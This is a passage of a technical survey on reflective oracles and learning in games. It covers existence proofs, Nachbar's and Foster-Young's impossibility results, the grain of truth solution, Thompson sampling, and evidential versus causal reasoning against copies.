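The *MIRIx Stanford report*, from a May 2015 workshop, proposes narrowing the choice of reflective oracle by adding a little noise to every oracle call and keeping the reflective oracles that remain as the noise shrinks to zero. The idea comes from trembling-hand perfection in game theory, which keeps only the equilibria that survive when players make rare mistakes.

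The noise removes some equilibria but not others. Suppose two agents each get 1 if both choose action 1, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone. Each agent's coin is then exactly at 1/2, so the oracle may answer 0. But if the other agent has even a tiny chance of choosing 1 by mistake, the coin rises above 1/2 and the oracle must answer 1, which removes this equilibrium. The noise doesn't help when the agents only need to show the same side, because a small chance of error doesn't make either of them want to leave heads-heads or tails-tails. It also doesn't stop the hunters from both choosing hare.

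*Cooperative oracles introduction* proposes choosing a reflective oracle whose outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In its example, two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, so there is a continuum of reflective oracles, and the proposal selects the one under which both programs always cooperate.

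But a plain Pareto test would accept every oracle. The oracle answers questions about all programs, and every program with payoffs has a counterpart with the opposite payoffs, so any change makes someone worse off. The proposal therefore ignores third parties that the two players' programs don't refer to. It also chooses only among answers that are already consistent, without changing the programs. For two agents that play best responses in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it changes nothing, because mutual defection is the only consistent outcome.

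An ordinary reflective oracle answers the two agents independently, so agents that randomise in the game of showing the same side must sometimes fail to match. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* describes an oracle that draws all its answers together at random. With probability 1/2 both agents receive "heads", and with probability 1/2 both receive "tails", so each side comes up half the time and the agents always match. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and traffic lights are a familiar example. The correlated oracle requires that no program's question depend on the oracle's answer to that same program, which excludes the liar.

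### Agents that use the oracle differently

The agents play a Nash equilibrium because their programs choose the best response to the probabilities the oracle reports. The oracle alone does not produce equilibria. *Reflective oracles and superationality* describes programs that use the same oracle but cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Such a program first uses the oracle to estimate its own strategy and its opponent's. It then checks whether both players would be better off if both shifted slightly towards some pair of actions. If so, it plays its action from that pair with a small probability and otherwise plays the strategy the oracle reported for it. This makes it slightly more likely to take that action than the oracle reported, so the report can be accurate only if no such shift exists. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the program can't settle on mutual defection, because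 both would gain from a small shift towards cooperation.

Against an opponent that always defects, the program can only settle on cooperating and being exploited, since any move towards defection would leave the opponent worse off. The post fixes this with a second rule that makes the program defect if its expected payoff is clearly below what it could guarantee itself. Two copies of the revised program still reach an outcome that they can't jointly improve. But if their minimum acceptable payoff is too high, both copies defect.

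These programs can also get stuck in the stag hunt. If both hunters go after hare, slightly raising the probability that each hunts stag makes both worse off, because a hunter who goes after stag will usually be alone. The local search therefore finds no improvement, although a large joint increase in that probability would help them both.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The definition places infinitely many conditions on the oracle's answers, which all affect one another, so it could have been impossible to satisfy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies it using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also a standard way to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

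The liar shows the idea in one dimension. A graph can show the oracle's answer probability x on the horizontal axis and the correct answer given x on the vertical axis. The correct answer is 1 for x below 1/2 and 0 for x above 1/2, so the graph jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2. A consistent oracle is a point where the graph meets the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. These two pieces of the graph never touch the diagonal, but the definition allows any answer when x is exactly 1/2. This fills the jump with a vertical segment, which crosses the diagonal at (1/2, 1/2).

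For all programs at once, the proof uses two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question. The other lists, for each program, a proposed probability that it outputs 1. The program's entry covers its current state as well as its text, so that a program partway through its calculation counts as a program too. A rule then takes any pair of tables and gives the corrections that the pair calls for:

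- If a program's proposed probability is above the threshold in a question, the corrected answer to that question is 1. If it is below, the corrected answer is 0. If they are equal, any answer probability is allowed.
- If a program's next step is an ordinary calculation, its corrected probability is the one currently listed for the state it moves to.
- If its next step is a coin flip, its corrected probability is the weighted average for the two states that may follow. An oracle call works in the same way, with the listed answer probability as the weight.
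- If the program stops with output 1 or 0, its corrected probability is 1 or 0.

A pair of tables that is among its own corrections describes a reflective oracle. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if the set of possible tables and the corrections meet certain conditions. The set of possible tables must be convex (it contains every average of its members) and compact (roughly, closed and bounded). The corrections for each pair must form a non-empty, closed and convex set. If a sequence of pairs and their corrections approaches a limit, the limiting correction must also be allowed for the limiting pair. The corrections meet both the convexity and limit conditions because the oracle can answer randomly at the threshold. If it could answer only 0 or 1, the allowed answers at a tie would be two separate points, which do not form a convex set. Because the tables are infinite,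 the proof needs Ky Fan's 1952 extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

By induction on the number of steps, the number the second table lists for a program is at least the probability that the program outputs 1 within any given time, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within that time. If the program halts with probability 1, both bounds converge to the probability that it outputs 1, so the table is correct.

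The proof doesn't show how to find the oracle. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which matters for agents with limited computing power, but none exists as a physical device.

### Solving the finite case as a game

Infinite tables are unnecessary when only finitely many questions matter. Fallenstein and colleagues take a list of n questions in which each program makes at most B oracle calls, all with questions on the list. They convert the list into an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers.

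The game has one main player for each question, who chooses 1 or 0. The player's probability of choosing 1 will be the oracle's probability of answering 1. Choosing 0 gives a payoff equal to the threshold t, while choosing 1 gives an expected payoff equal to the probability that the question's program outputs 1. The player therefore prefers 1 when that probability is above t, prefers 0 when it is below, and is indifferent when they are equal, as the definition requires.

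But the program's output may depend on this player's answer. Suppose the program is the liar and the player's own move serves as the oracle's answer. If the player chose 1, the liar would output 0 and the player would score 0. Choosing 0 would score 0.5, so the player would always choose 0. The liar would then always output 1, making the oracle's answer false.

The construction therefore adds "copy" players, who provide independent samples with the same probability as the main player. An auxiliary player for each copy player enforces this equality. The copy player earns 1 by matching the auxiliary player, while the auxiliary player earns 1 if it matches the main player and the copy player does not. If the main player chooses 1 with probability x and the copy player does so with probability c, the auxiliary player expects c(1 − x) from choosing 0 and (1 − c)x from choosing 1. These payoffs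 are equal only when c = x, which must hold at any equilibrium.

The full game has n(2B + 1) players. The liar has one question and one call, so its game has three players. The main player gets 0.5 from choosing 0 and expects 1 − x from choosing 1, so the only equilibrium has x = 0.5, as before. Any method that finds Nash equilibria in finite games will therefore also find a reflective oracle for a finite list of questions, and the converse is also true.

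### Programs that may never halt

So far every program has halted with probability 1, but an agent can't always tell whether its opponent's program will. The earlier program that shows heads with probability 1/2 and otherwise runs forever leaves half of the probability unassigned.

The existence proof already covers such programs, because it gives every program a number between its probability of outputting 1 and 1 minus its probability of outputting 0. Kusum and Wyeth and colleagues make this number, the program's cutoff, part of the definition. The oracle answers 1 for thresholds below the cutoff and 0 for thresholds above it, and may randomise only at the cutoff. For the program above, with 1 for heads, the cutoff can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. If it is 2/3, the oracle has split the missing probability of 1/2 into 1/6 for heads and 1/3 for tails.

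The cutoff can also be used to replace a program that may loop with one that doesn't. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor describe a substitute that combines the halving search with coin flips. It queries the oracle on whether the original program's cutoff is above 1/2, then flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, it outputs the oracle's answer and stops; if tails, it repeats the process with a threshold of 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer. For a cutoff of 2/3, the oracle's answers are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so the substitute outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. The substitute stops with probability 1 and outputs each value at least as often as the original did.

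An agent that uses these completed probabilities never gets stuck waiting for a prediction. But a reflective oracle is not a halting oracle, and the probability it fills in doesn't predict the program's behavior. Suppose a referee enters heads for every program that never answers. The program above then effectively shows heads every time, yet a reflective oracle may give it a cutoff of 1/2, and an agent relying on that oracle would be wrong about the game. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this mismatch by treating the completed probabilities as the player's strategy, so they determine the actual play as well as the prediction.

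A reflective oracle has a lot of freedom in how it fills in missing probabilities. If a program never outputs anything, the oracle can give it any cutoff on each input. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that for any probability distribution over sequences, even one that no ordinary program can compute, some reflective oracle makes it computable. No single oracle does this for every distribution, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, and there are more distributions than that.

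### More actions and more rounds

An agent with more than two actions can compare them in pairs. It compares action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on through the remaining actions. Each comparison uses a coin like E for the two actions. A losing action is never better than the one that beat it, so the last winner is always a best response.

In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to use each action a third of the time, which makes every comparison a tie. If an agent compares rock with paper first, the oracle must choose each with probability 1/2. When the agent then compares the winner with scissors, the oracle must choose scissors with probability 1/3. The agent therefore plays rock and paper with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 each.

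Predicting programs with more than two outputs requires a slightly different oracle. Wyeth and colleagues give each possible output its own cutoff and require the cutoffs to add up to 1. Without this requirement, a program that never halts could have a cutoff of 1 for rock, for paper and for scissors, which would not be a coherent set of beliefs. When the players have different sets of actions, the cutoffs must add up to 1 within each player's set. Using a separate oracle for each player would be more complicated, because the oracles would have to answer questions about one another.

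Wyeth and colleagues also extend the equilibrium result to games with many rounds, in which later payoffs count for less and agents' strategies depend on the history so far. They show that an agent with the oracle can compute an optimal strategy against any opponents whose strategies are also computable with the oracle. The agent plans ahead to estimate the value of each action and queries the oracle to choose between actions, which again resolves ties. They then use the recursion theorem to write a set of programs that each compute the best response to the rest. The resulting strategies are optimal after every possible history, including those that would never occur if every agent followed its strategy. Each program still contains the source code of all the others, so no agent has to learn which program it is facing.

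## Choosing a prior over the other agent's program

An agent that can't read its opponent's source code has to learn from the opponent's moves. It starts with a prior over the programs the opponent might be running. To forecast the next move, it averages the programs' forecasts, weighting each by its program's probability. After seeing the move, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each program's weight by the probability that program gave to the move and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. This works well when the prior includes the opponent's program, which is hard to ensure because the opponent is also learning and its behaviour depends on its own prior.

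### What prior weight buys

Suppose the opponent's true program has prior weight w and gives some sequence of moves probability P. The agent's own probability for the sequence is a weighted sum over all the programs it considers. The true program contributes wP to this sum, and the other programs can only add to it, so the true probability of any sequence is at most 1/w times the probability the agent gave it.

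This limits the total error of the agent's forecasts. A standard measure of error is relative entropy, the expected logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the forecast probability. It is zero for a perfect forecast, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The expected errors in the individual rounds add up to the error for the whole sequence, so the expected total is at most ln(1/w), however many rounds the agents play. For w = 1/1000, this is about 6.9 nats.

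If the opponent's program is deterministic, the agent's probability for the whole sequence of moves at least halves each time it gives the actual move a probability of 1/2 or less. Ten such rounds would bring it to 1/1024 or less, which is below the minimum of 1/1000, so there can be at most nine. If the opponent flips coins between two actions, each forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 nats to the agent's expected excess log loss. That loss can total at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, so the expected number of rounds with errors that large is at most 6.9/0.02, or about 345.

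The bound grows slowly as the true program's weight w shrinks. Cutting w from a thousandth to a millionth only doubles the bound, to 13.8 nats. But if the true program has weight zero, there is no bound. An agent can avoid this by putting all programs in a numbered list and giving each one some weight, for example 1/2 to the first, 1/4 to the second and so on.

No prior can prepare an agent for every possible strategy, either. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) describes an opponent that always takes whichever of two actions the agent considers less likely, so the agent's forecast is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. This opponent is similar to program D, and one exists for every forecasting method, Bayesian or not.

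### From good forecasts to equilibrium

Accurate forecasts lead to equilibrium if the agents also act on them optimally. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) prove this in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* for infinitely repeated games in which later payoffs count for less and each agent knows its own payoffs, though not necessarily the others'.

In the original sense of the phrase, an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the others' actual strategies. Under this condition, or the weaker one given earlier that the beliefs not rule out anything with a real chance of happening, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, for any ε > 0. "Close" means that the probabilities of what happens from then on nearly match those in the equilibrium.

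The agents may still be wrong about situations that never arise. Suppose an agent keeps cooperating in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma because it thinks a single defection would bring endless punishment. Its opponent might actually forgive a defection, but the agent never finds out. The theorem still holds because the two agents behave as they would in an equilibrium where the opponent really would punish.

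Kalai and Lehrer's theorem assumes that each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some weight to what the others actually do. It doesn't explain how agents could have such beliefs when each agent's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that same class. If each agent gives some weight to every strategy in such a class and picks a best response from within it, every agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

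A class that contains only one Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition but leaves the agents nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best response but is too large for any prior to cover.

### A small class that works

Kalai and Lehrer's example uses grim-trigger strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Let g_t be the strategy that cooperates before round t and defects from round t on, but starts defecting permanently earlier if either agent defects. So g_1 always defects, and g_∞ never defects first.

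Suppose an agent is certain that its opponent uses one of these strategies, with any prior over which one. Once either agent has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the agent should too. Before that, the agent's only decision is when to start defecting. Whatever round it chooses, its plan is one of the strategies g_t, so the class contains a best response to every prior over the class.

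With the payoffs given earlier, suppose that a payoff one round later counts for 0.9 as much. Both agents have cooperated so far, and the agent is sure its opponent will cooperate this round. If the agent waits one more round before defecting, it loses 2 now, because it gets 3 instead of 5. When it defects next round, it gains 4 if the opponent is still cooperating, because it gets 5 instead of 1. If h is the probability that the opponent defects next round, the expected gain from waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 × (1 − h) now. This exceeds the loss of 2 when h is below 4/9, so in that case the agent shouldn't defect yet.

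Depending on their priors, two such agents either cooperate forever or both defect from some round on. In either case, each has learned to predict the other.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out how fragile the example is. Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is enough to break it. Suppose an agent thinks its opponent is equally likely to be tit-for-tat or g_1. The following table gives the total discounted payoff of three plans:

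| Agent's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against g_1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, but defect forever if the opponent defects | 30 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Defect forever | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Defect once, then cooperate if the opponent's first move was cooperation | 29.3 | 10 | 19.65 |

The last plan is best. The opening defection protects the agent against g_1, and if the opponent is tit-for-tat, one round of cooperation restores mutual cooperation. But no grim-trigger strategy returns to cooperation after defecting, and tit-for-tat doesn't open with a defection, so this best response is outside the enlarged class. Spreading a very small weight over the other grim-trigger strategies doesn't change the result.

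Even with the new plan added to the class, another best response could be missing, as with the lists of strategies discussed earlier. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about.

### Losing forever without learning why

Nachbar considers a class of only three strategies for matching pennies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin flip every round. Suppose each agent gives some weight to all three. An optimal plan for the matcher is to show either side in the first round, then show the opponent's first-round choice in every later round. The mismatcher can do the same but show the opposite of the opponent's first-round choice. Neither plan is in the class, because both depend on what the opponent did.

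Suppose both agents happen to show heads in the first round. From then on the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails, so the matcher loses every time. In the second round the matcher sees tails after heads, which rules out both constant strategies and leaves only the fair coin. Any choice is optimal against a fair coin, so the matcher has no reason to stop showing heads, and it believes its losses are due to chance.

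The matcher follows Bayes' rule and acts optimally on its beliefs. But its prior assigned zero probability to a strategy that responds to the first round, so its forecast stays at 1/2 while the opponent shows tails with certainty. The same thing happens in fictitious play, a learning model in which each player adapts to the other's past moves but treats the other as a coin of unknown bias, certain that it does not adapt.

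### Nachbar's impossibility theorem

These failures could be due to badly chosen classes. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that in many games no choice of class would satisfy three conditions together, whatever the agents' beliefs:

- **Learnability.** Whenever both agents use strategies from the class, each agent's forecasts of the next move become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of the rounds.
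- **Consistency.** For every ε > 0, the class contains a strategy that comes within ε of the best the agent can expect, given its beliefs. This must remain true after every history that the agent considers possible.
- **Diversity.** For each strategy in the class, there is also a deterministic one whose chosen action always has more than some fixed probability ξ under the original strategy. In addition, given any deterministic strategy for one agent and any rule that translates its actions into the other agent's actions, the other agent's class contains a deterministic strategy that plays the translated action in nearly every round when the two meet.

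The theorem applies to sufficiently impatient agents if neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is never worse than any other, whatever the opponent does. It applies at any level of patience if the most an agent can guarantee itself with a single fixed action is less than its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff an opponent's mixed strategy can hold it to when it responds optimally. In matching pennies these two payoffs are 0 and 1/2, so the theorem applies however patient the agents are. Defection is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the grim-trigger class doesn't contradict the theorem.

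The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any deterministic strategy the matcher might use, this is a strategy in the mismatcher's class that shows the opposite side in nearly every round. Diversity ensures that it exists, and learnability ensures that the matcher would come to predict its play if they met. The matcher would then expect to earn almost nothing by keeping its strategy, although it could expect 1/2 by flipping coins. So its strategy can't have been optimal given its beliefs, even if it never meets the evil twin.

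Agents can't avoid the theorem by randomising. If a randomising strategy is optimal, so is every deterministic strategy that only takes actions the randomising one might take. Diversity guarantees that the class contains one of these deterministic strategies. Its evil twin shows that it isn't optimal, so the randomising strategy isn't either. The fixed probability ξ extends the argument to strategies that are only approximately optimal, so tolerating small losses doesn't avoid the theorem either.

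Diversity is a weak condition on a class of programs. Nachbar shows that it holds for the class of all Turing machine strategies, whether deterministic or randomized, and for the class of strategies that depend only on the last few rounds. Adding more complicated programs to the class makes the best response even more complicated than the programs added. So in matching pennies, no prior over ordinary programs can have all the properties the two agents need.

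Norman (2022) questions whether learnability has to cover the whole class. Convergence to Nash equilibrium only requires that agents can learn optimal play, and Norman shows that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests the larger change of replacing ordinary Bayesian beliefs with infra-Bayesianism, a theory that allows agents to have only partial models.

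### Foster and Young's theorem about uncertain payoffs

Nachbar's result concerns the range of strategies that agents consider. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) places no restriction on this range or on how agents learn from past moves. Its result comes from small uncertainties about payoffs.

The model starts with a two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, such as matching pennies. Before play begins, nature adds a small random amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution over a short interval. Each agent knows the distribution and its own payoffs, but not the other agent's payoffs. The agents then play forever, see every move and optimise exactly, with any discount factors below 1.

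If the interval is short enough, at least one agent never learns to predict the other, for almost every draw of the payoffs. An agent learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed. Play also fails to approach Nash equilibrium.

To see why, suppose the matcher now gets 1.01 for matching on heads and still 1 for matching on tails, and cares only about the current round. If it gives the opponent's heads probability q, it is indifferent only when 1.01q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. With any higher forecast it is certain to show heads, and with any lower one, tails. A mismatcher that predicts this choice well will show the other side for certain, which makes the matcher's forecast badly wrong. Both agents can therefore predict well only if both randomise, which requires both to be exactly indifferent.

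An agent's forecast depends on its prior and the moves so far, but not on the other agent's private payoffs. There are finitely many histories of each length, so the agent can make only countably many forecasts. Each forecast makes the agent indifferent at only one value of the payoff for matching on heads. If that payoff is drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that it equals any of these values is zero.

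Patient agents are harder to analyse because a loss now might bring a gain later. Foster and Young prove that good prediction would force both agents to randomise for many consecutive rounds, and that the payoffs that make this optimal also have probability zero. They extend the result to any finite game whose payoffs receive normally distributed errors. These errors can be large enough to turn the original game into one like matching pennies, so there is always a positive probability that prediction fails.

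An outside observer might not notice the failure in matching pennies, because fictitious players show each side about half the time in the long run, as in equilibrium. But in almost every round, each player chooses deterministically while the other's forecast is close to 50:50.

### A large class that contains its own best responses

The large class that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found contains every strategy that a probabilistic Turing machine can compute with access to one reflective oracle that all the agents share. It includes all ordinary computable strategies. In their 2016 paper, they concentrated on games whose rules the agents don't know, and suggested without proving it that the class could also satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues later corrected and extended the construction, and gave the first full proof that it solves Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

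The class works only if an agent can give weight to every strategy in it, and if the class contains both the resulting average and a best response to that average.

With ordinary programs, the first two requirements conflict. A complete list of programs includes some that never answer, and no program can remove exactly those from the list. If the agent averages over the whole list, the probabilities may add up to less than 1. Averaging only over programs that always answer would avoid this, but no program can compute that average. The oracle resolves the conflict by filling in the missing probabilities, so that every program on the list represents a complete strategy.

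When the prior weights add up to 1 and a program can calculate them to any precision, an agent can easily compute the average with the oracle. But for many priors that favour simple programs, a program can only approximate the weights from below, and their total is less than 1. To forecast a move, an agent has to divide the probability of the history including that move by the probability of the history without it. If both approximations keep rising, their ratio may go up or down, so it can't be reliably approximated from below.

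Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a program Q that forecasts by referring to itself:

1. Q fetches its own source code.
2. It uses the oracle to estimate the probability that its own completed strategy gives to the moves so far.
3. For each strategy in the class, it multiplies the prior weight by that strategy's probability for the moves so far and the proposed next move. It adds up the results and divides by the probability from step 2.
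4. It chooses the next move with the probabilities calculated in step 3. If these add up to less than 1, Q may never answer, and the oracle assigns the missing probability.

Q doesn't run itself in step 2, so the calculation doesn't loop. The oracle can only add to the probabilities in step 3, and multiplying them by the probability of the earlier moves cancels the division. The completed strategy, ζ, therefore gives any sequence of moves at least the weighted sum of the probabilities that the strategies in the class give it. That sum is at least w times the probability given by any strategy with weight w. Wyeth and colleagues say that ζ "dominates" the class, in a sense unrelated to payoffs. An agent that uses ζ to forecast its opponent therefore gets the ln(1/w) bound against every strategy in the class.

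The remaining requirement follows from the earlier result that the oracle lets an agent compute a best response to any strategies in the class. An agent that expects each opponent to play ζ can therefore compute a best response, which is also in the class. Its opponents also use ζ, so they already give this response some weight. Kalai and Lehrer's conditions therefore hold, and Wyeth and colleagues conclude that in any computable infinitely repeated game such agents almost surely come to play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, for every ε > 0.

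In matching pennies between very impatient agents, both end up showing each side about half the time, and neither can predict the other's choices. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent never needs to randomise: whenever a randomising strategy is optimal, some deterministic one is equally good. But by Nachbar's argument about evil twins, no deterministic strategy in this class can be optimal in matching pennies if the agents can learn to predict everything in the class. The agents' forecasts must therefore sometimes make both sides of the penny exactly equally good, and the oracle breaks these ties at random.

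The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents approach. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has many equilibria when the agents are patient, including permanent cooperation and permanent defection. There is also no general limit on how long convergence takes. The ln(1/w) bound applies to the total expected error, some of which can occur very late.

### How the class escapes Nachbar's theorem

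The oracle class satisfies learnability and consistency. It also satisfies the part of diversity about translating actions, because a program can relabel another program's output. However, it does not contain a deterministic counterpart for every randomising strategy.

Wyeth and colleagues prove this with another diagonal argument. They number all the programs and define a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle on whether program number t would play action 1 with probability above 1/2 after the moves so far. The strategy plays action 1 if the answer is no and the other action if it is yes. If program t is deterministic, the strategy is certain to play a different action from it in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from some numbered program, so in some round it takes an action to which the new strategy gives probability zero. Therefore, no deterministic strategy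 in the class can be the counterpart that Nachbar's condition requires.

It is easy to find a counterpart for an ordinary coin-flipping program that always answers. The counterpart can calculate the probability of each action to within 0.1 and choose one that is clearly probable enough. If the original program uses a reflective oracle, the calculation must use the oracle too. The oracle's answers may be random near a tie, so the choice may also be random.

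Nachbar defends the condition by arguing that a careful agent should allow for simple deterministic variants of any strategy it considers possible. In some cases, though, no program in the class could play such a variant, so the agents here aren't careless to ignore it. Still, Nachbar concludes more broadly that learnable and consistent beliefs must have some kind of equilibrium assumption built into them. The shared oracle builds in such an assumption, because its answers are already consistent with how all the agents use them. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all agents have the same oracle.

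### Whether the escape survives small changes in payoffs

Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why Foster and Young's theorem doesn't contradict theirs. First, their class is countable and their games are computable, so payoffs can't change by arbitrary real numbers. Second, the oracle can fill in missing probabilities freely, which lets it shift the agents' forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

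Despite the second reason, a fixed oracle can't produce a tie for every choice of payoffs. It gives ζ one forecast after each finite history, and there are only countably many such histories. If the matcher cares only about the current round, each forecast produces a tie for only one value of the payoff for matching on heads, as in Foster and Young's argument. So only countably many values can produce a tie.

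This is enough for the convergence theorem, because there are also only countably many computable payoffs. The theorem still applies if the matcher gets 1.01 for matching on heads, or any other number that a program can calculate to any precision. But a number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost certainly not computable, so if the modeller fixes the oracle first and then draws the payoffs from such a distribution, Foster and Young's obstacle applies in full again.

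An oracle chosen after the payoffs are drawn could provide access to them, since every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. But the oracle also determines the agents' forecasts, which would then depend on payoffs that are supposed to be private. Foster and Young explicitly exclude this, since an agent can't base its forecasts on information it doesn't have.

Letting agents optimise approximately is more promising. Suppose the matcher gets 1.01 for matching on heads and both agents flip fair coins. The matcher expects 0.5025 per round and could get 0.505 by always showing heads, so it loses 0.0025. The mismatcher loses nothing. Fair coin flips are therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium of the changed game for ε = 0.0025, and the agents' forecasts are exactly right. Foster and Young's proof doesn't apply, because it relies on agents that stop randomising for any gain,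 however small. Nachbar's theorem also covers agents that accept small losses, so it would still apply to this approach without the oracle.

### When the agents don't know the game

So far, each agent has known its own payoffs and been uncertain only about the other agents. If it also has to learn how the game works, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein attribute this to actions that might do permanent damage. A Bayesian agent avoids such an action if it looks too risky, and so never learns whether its belief about the risk was correct.

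Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.5 every round. Action B either gives 1 every round or, after a single use, reduces all future rewards to 0. An agent that assigns these two possibilities probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 expects B to average 0.4 per round, so it chooses A. The results of A give it no evidence about B, so it chooses A forever. If B was in fact safe, the agent gets only half the reward it could have had, even though its prior gave the truth a weight of 0.4 and all its forecasts were correct. The ln(1/w) bound covers only the results of actions the agent takes.

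Thompson sampling makes the agent explore more. Instead of averaging over its hypotheses, the agent does the following:

1. It picks one hypothesis about its whole environment at random, in proportion to the hypotheses' current weights.
2. It acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certainly true.
3. It updates the weights on everything it has seen and picks again.

In the example, the agent has a 0.4 probability of picking the hypothesis that B is safe, in which case it tries B. Later payoffs count for less, and each trial lasts until the payoffs still to come would make up only a fraction ε of the total value counted from the start of the trial. If payoffs count for 0.9 as much with each round of delay, this takes 7 rounds for ε = 1/2 and 44 rounds for ε = 0.01. The agent lowers ε towards zero over time, so the trials get longer.

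The hypotheses now describe everything outside the agent, including the rules and any other agents, so the agent need not know at first that it has opponents. Wyeth and colleagues show that Thompson sampling over all the environments computable with the oracle is itself computable with the oracle, provided the prior weights add up to exactly 1 and can be calculated to any precision with the oracle. If the weights added up to less than 1, the agent might try to pick a hypothesis and get none. Because the Thompson samplers are computable with the oracle, the environment each agent faces, including the other samplers, is among its hypotheses.

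Under these conditions, for every ε > 0, the probability that each agent is playing an ε-best response goes to 1. This holds for any computable game, including games that never repeat. However, the agents no longer maximise expected payoff given their beliefs, because they use Thompson sampling and so take risks that a Bayes-optimal agent would sometimes refuse.

Those risks can be serious, and the theorem doesn't measure the damage because it compares what an agent earns with the best it could still earn from its current position. If B is the harmful action, the agent will eventually try it and earn 0 forever after. No strategy could do better from there, so the agent's play counts as optimal.

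Another agent can be a trap of the same kind. Suppose a Thompson sampler plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against g_∞, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. As long as both cooperate, the sampler can't distinguish g_∞ from an opponent that always cooperates, so the relative weights of these two hypotheses don't change. If it keeps sampling hypotheses, it will eventually pick the one where the opponent always cooperates, and defect. Once the sampler has learned to defect forever too, both agents are playing best responses, but they earn 1 per round instead of 3.

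## Deciding whether an agent's own choice is evidence about the other agent

The agents in the models so far compare their actions while holding the other agent's behaviour fixed. This is questionable when the other agent runs a similar program. Suppose an agent in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma knows that its opponent is an exact copy, running the same deterministic code on the same input. The copy will do whatever the agent does, so either both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. But the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice, and defecting still gives the agent a higher payoff whichever action the copy takes.

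In a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, a causal decision theorist defects because it judges an action by what the action causes, while an evidential decision theorist cooperates because it judges an action by how good it would be to learn that it had taken that action. A modeller has to pick one of these theories before asking whether beliefs are stable, because stability requires each agent to act optimally on its beliefs, and which action is optimal depends on the theory.

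### How similar the programs have to be

Suppose the other agent matches the agent's choice with probability r, whichever action the agent takes. An evidential reasoner expects 3r from cooperating, because it gets 3 if the other agent matches it and 0 otherwise. It expects r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r from defecting, because it gets 1 if the other agent matches it and 5 otherwise. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3r > 5 − 4r, or r > 5/7 (about 0.714). At r = 0.9, the expected payoff is 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

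A causal reasoner uses the same probability q that the other agent cooperates when evaluating either action. It expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1 from defecting. Defecting is better by q + 1, so the causal reasoner defects at every r.

The threshold of 5/7 assumes that a match is equally likely after either action. More generally, the other agent might cooperate with probability a if the first agent cooperates and probability b if the first agent defects. An evidential reasoner then cooperates only if 3a is greater than 1 + 4b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the first agent's choice is evidence about the other agent's, but defecting still has the higher expected payoff, 3 compared with 2.7.

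An agent can exceed the threshold without being confident that it faces a copy. Suppose it assigns probability s to facing an exact copy and otherwise expects its opponent to flip a fair coin. Then r = s + (1 − s)/2, which is above 5/7 whenever s is above 3/7.

### Beliefs about universes that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) derives such matching probabilities from an agent's prior. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A universe therefore describes both the agent and everything around it, including other agents. The agent updates its beliefs about universes after each of its own actions as well as after each observation, so it predicts its own behaviour in the same way as everyone else's.

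Suppose there are two possible universes, each with prior probability 1/2. In universe A, both agents cooperate with probability 0.9, and in universe B, both cooperate with probability 0.1. Within each universe the two agents randomise independently. An evidential reasoner compares its actions as follows:

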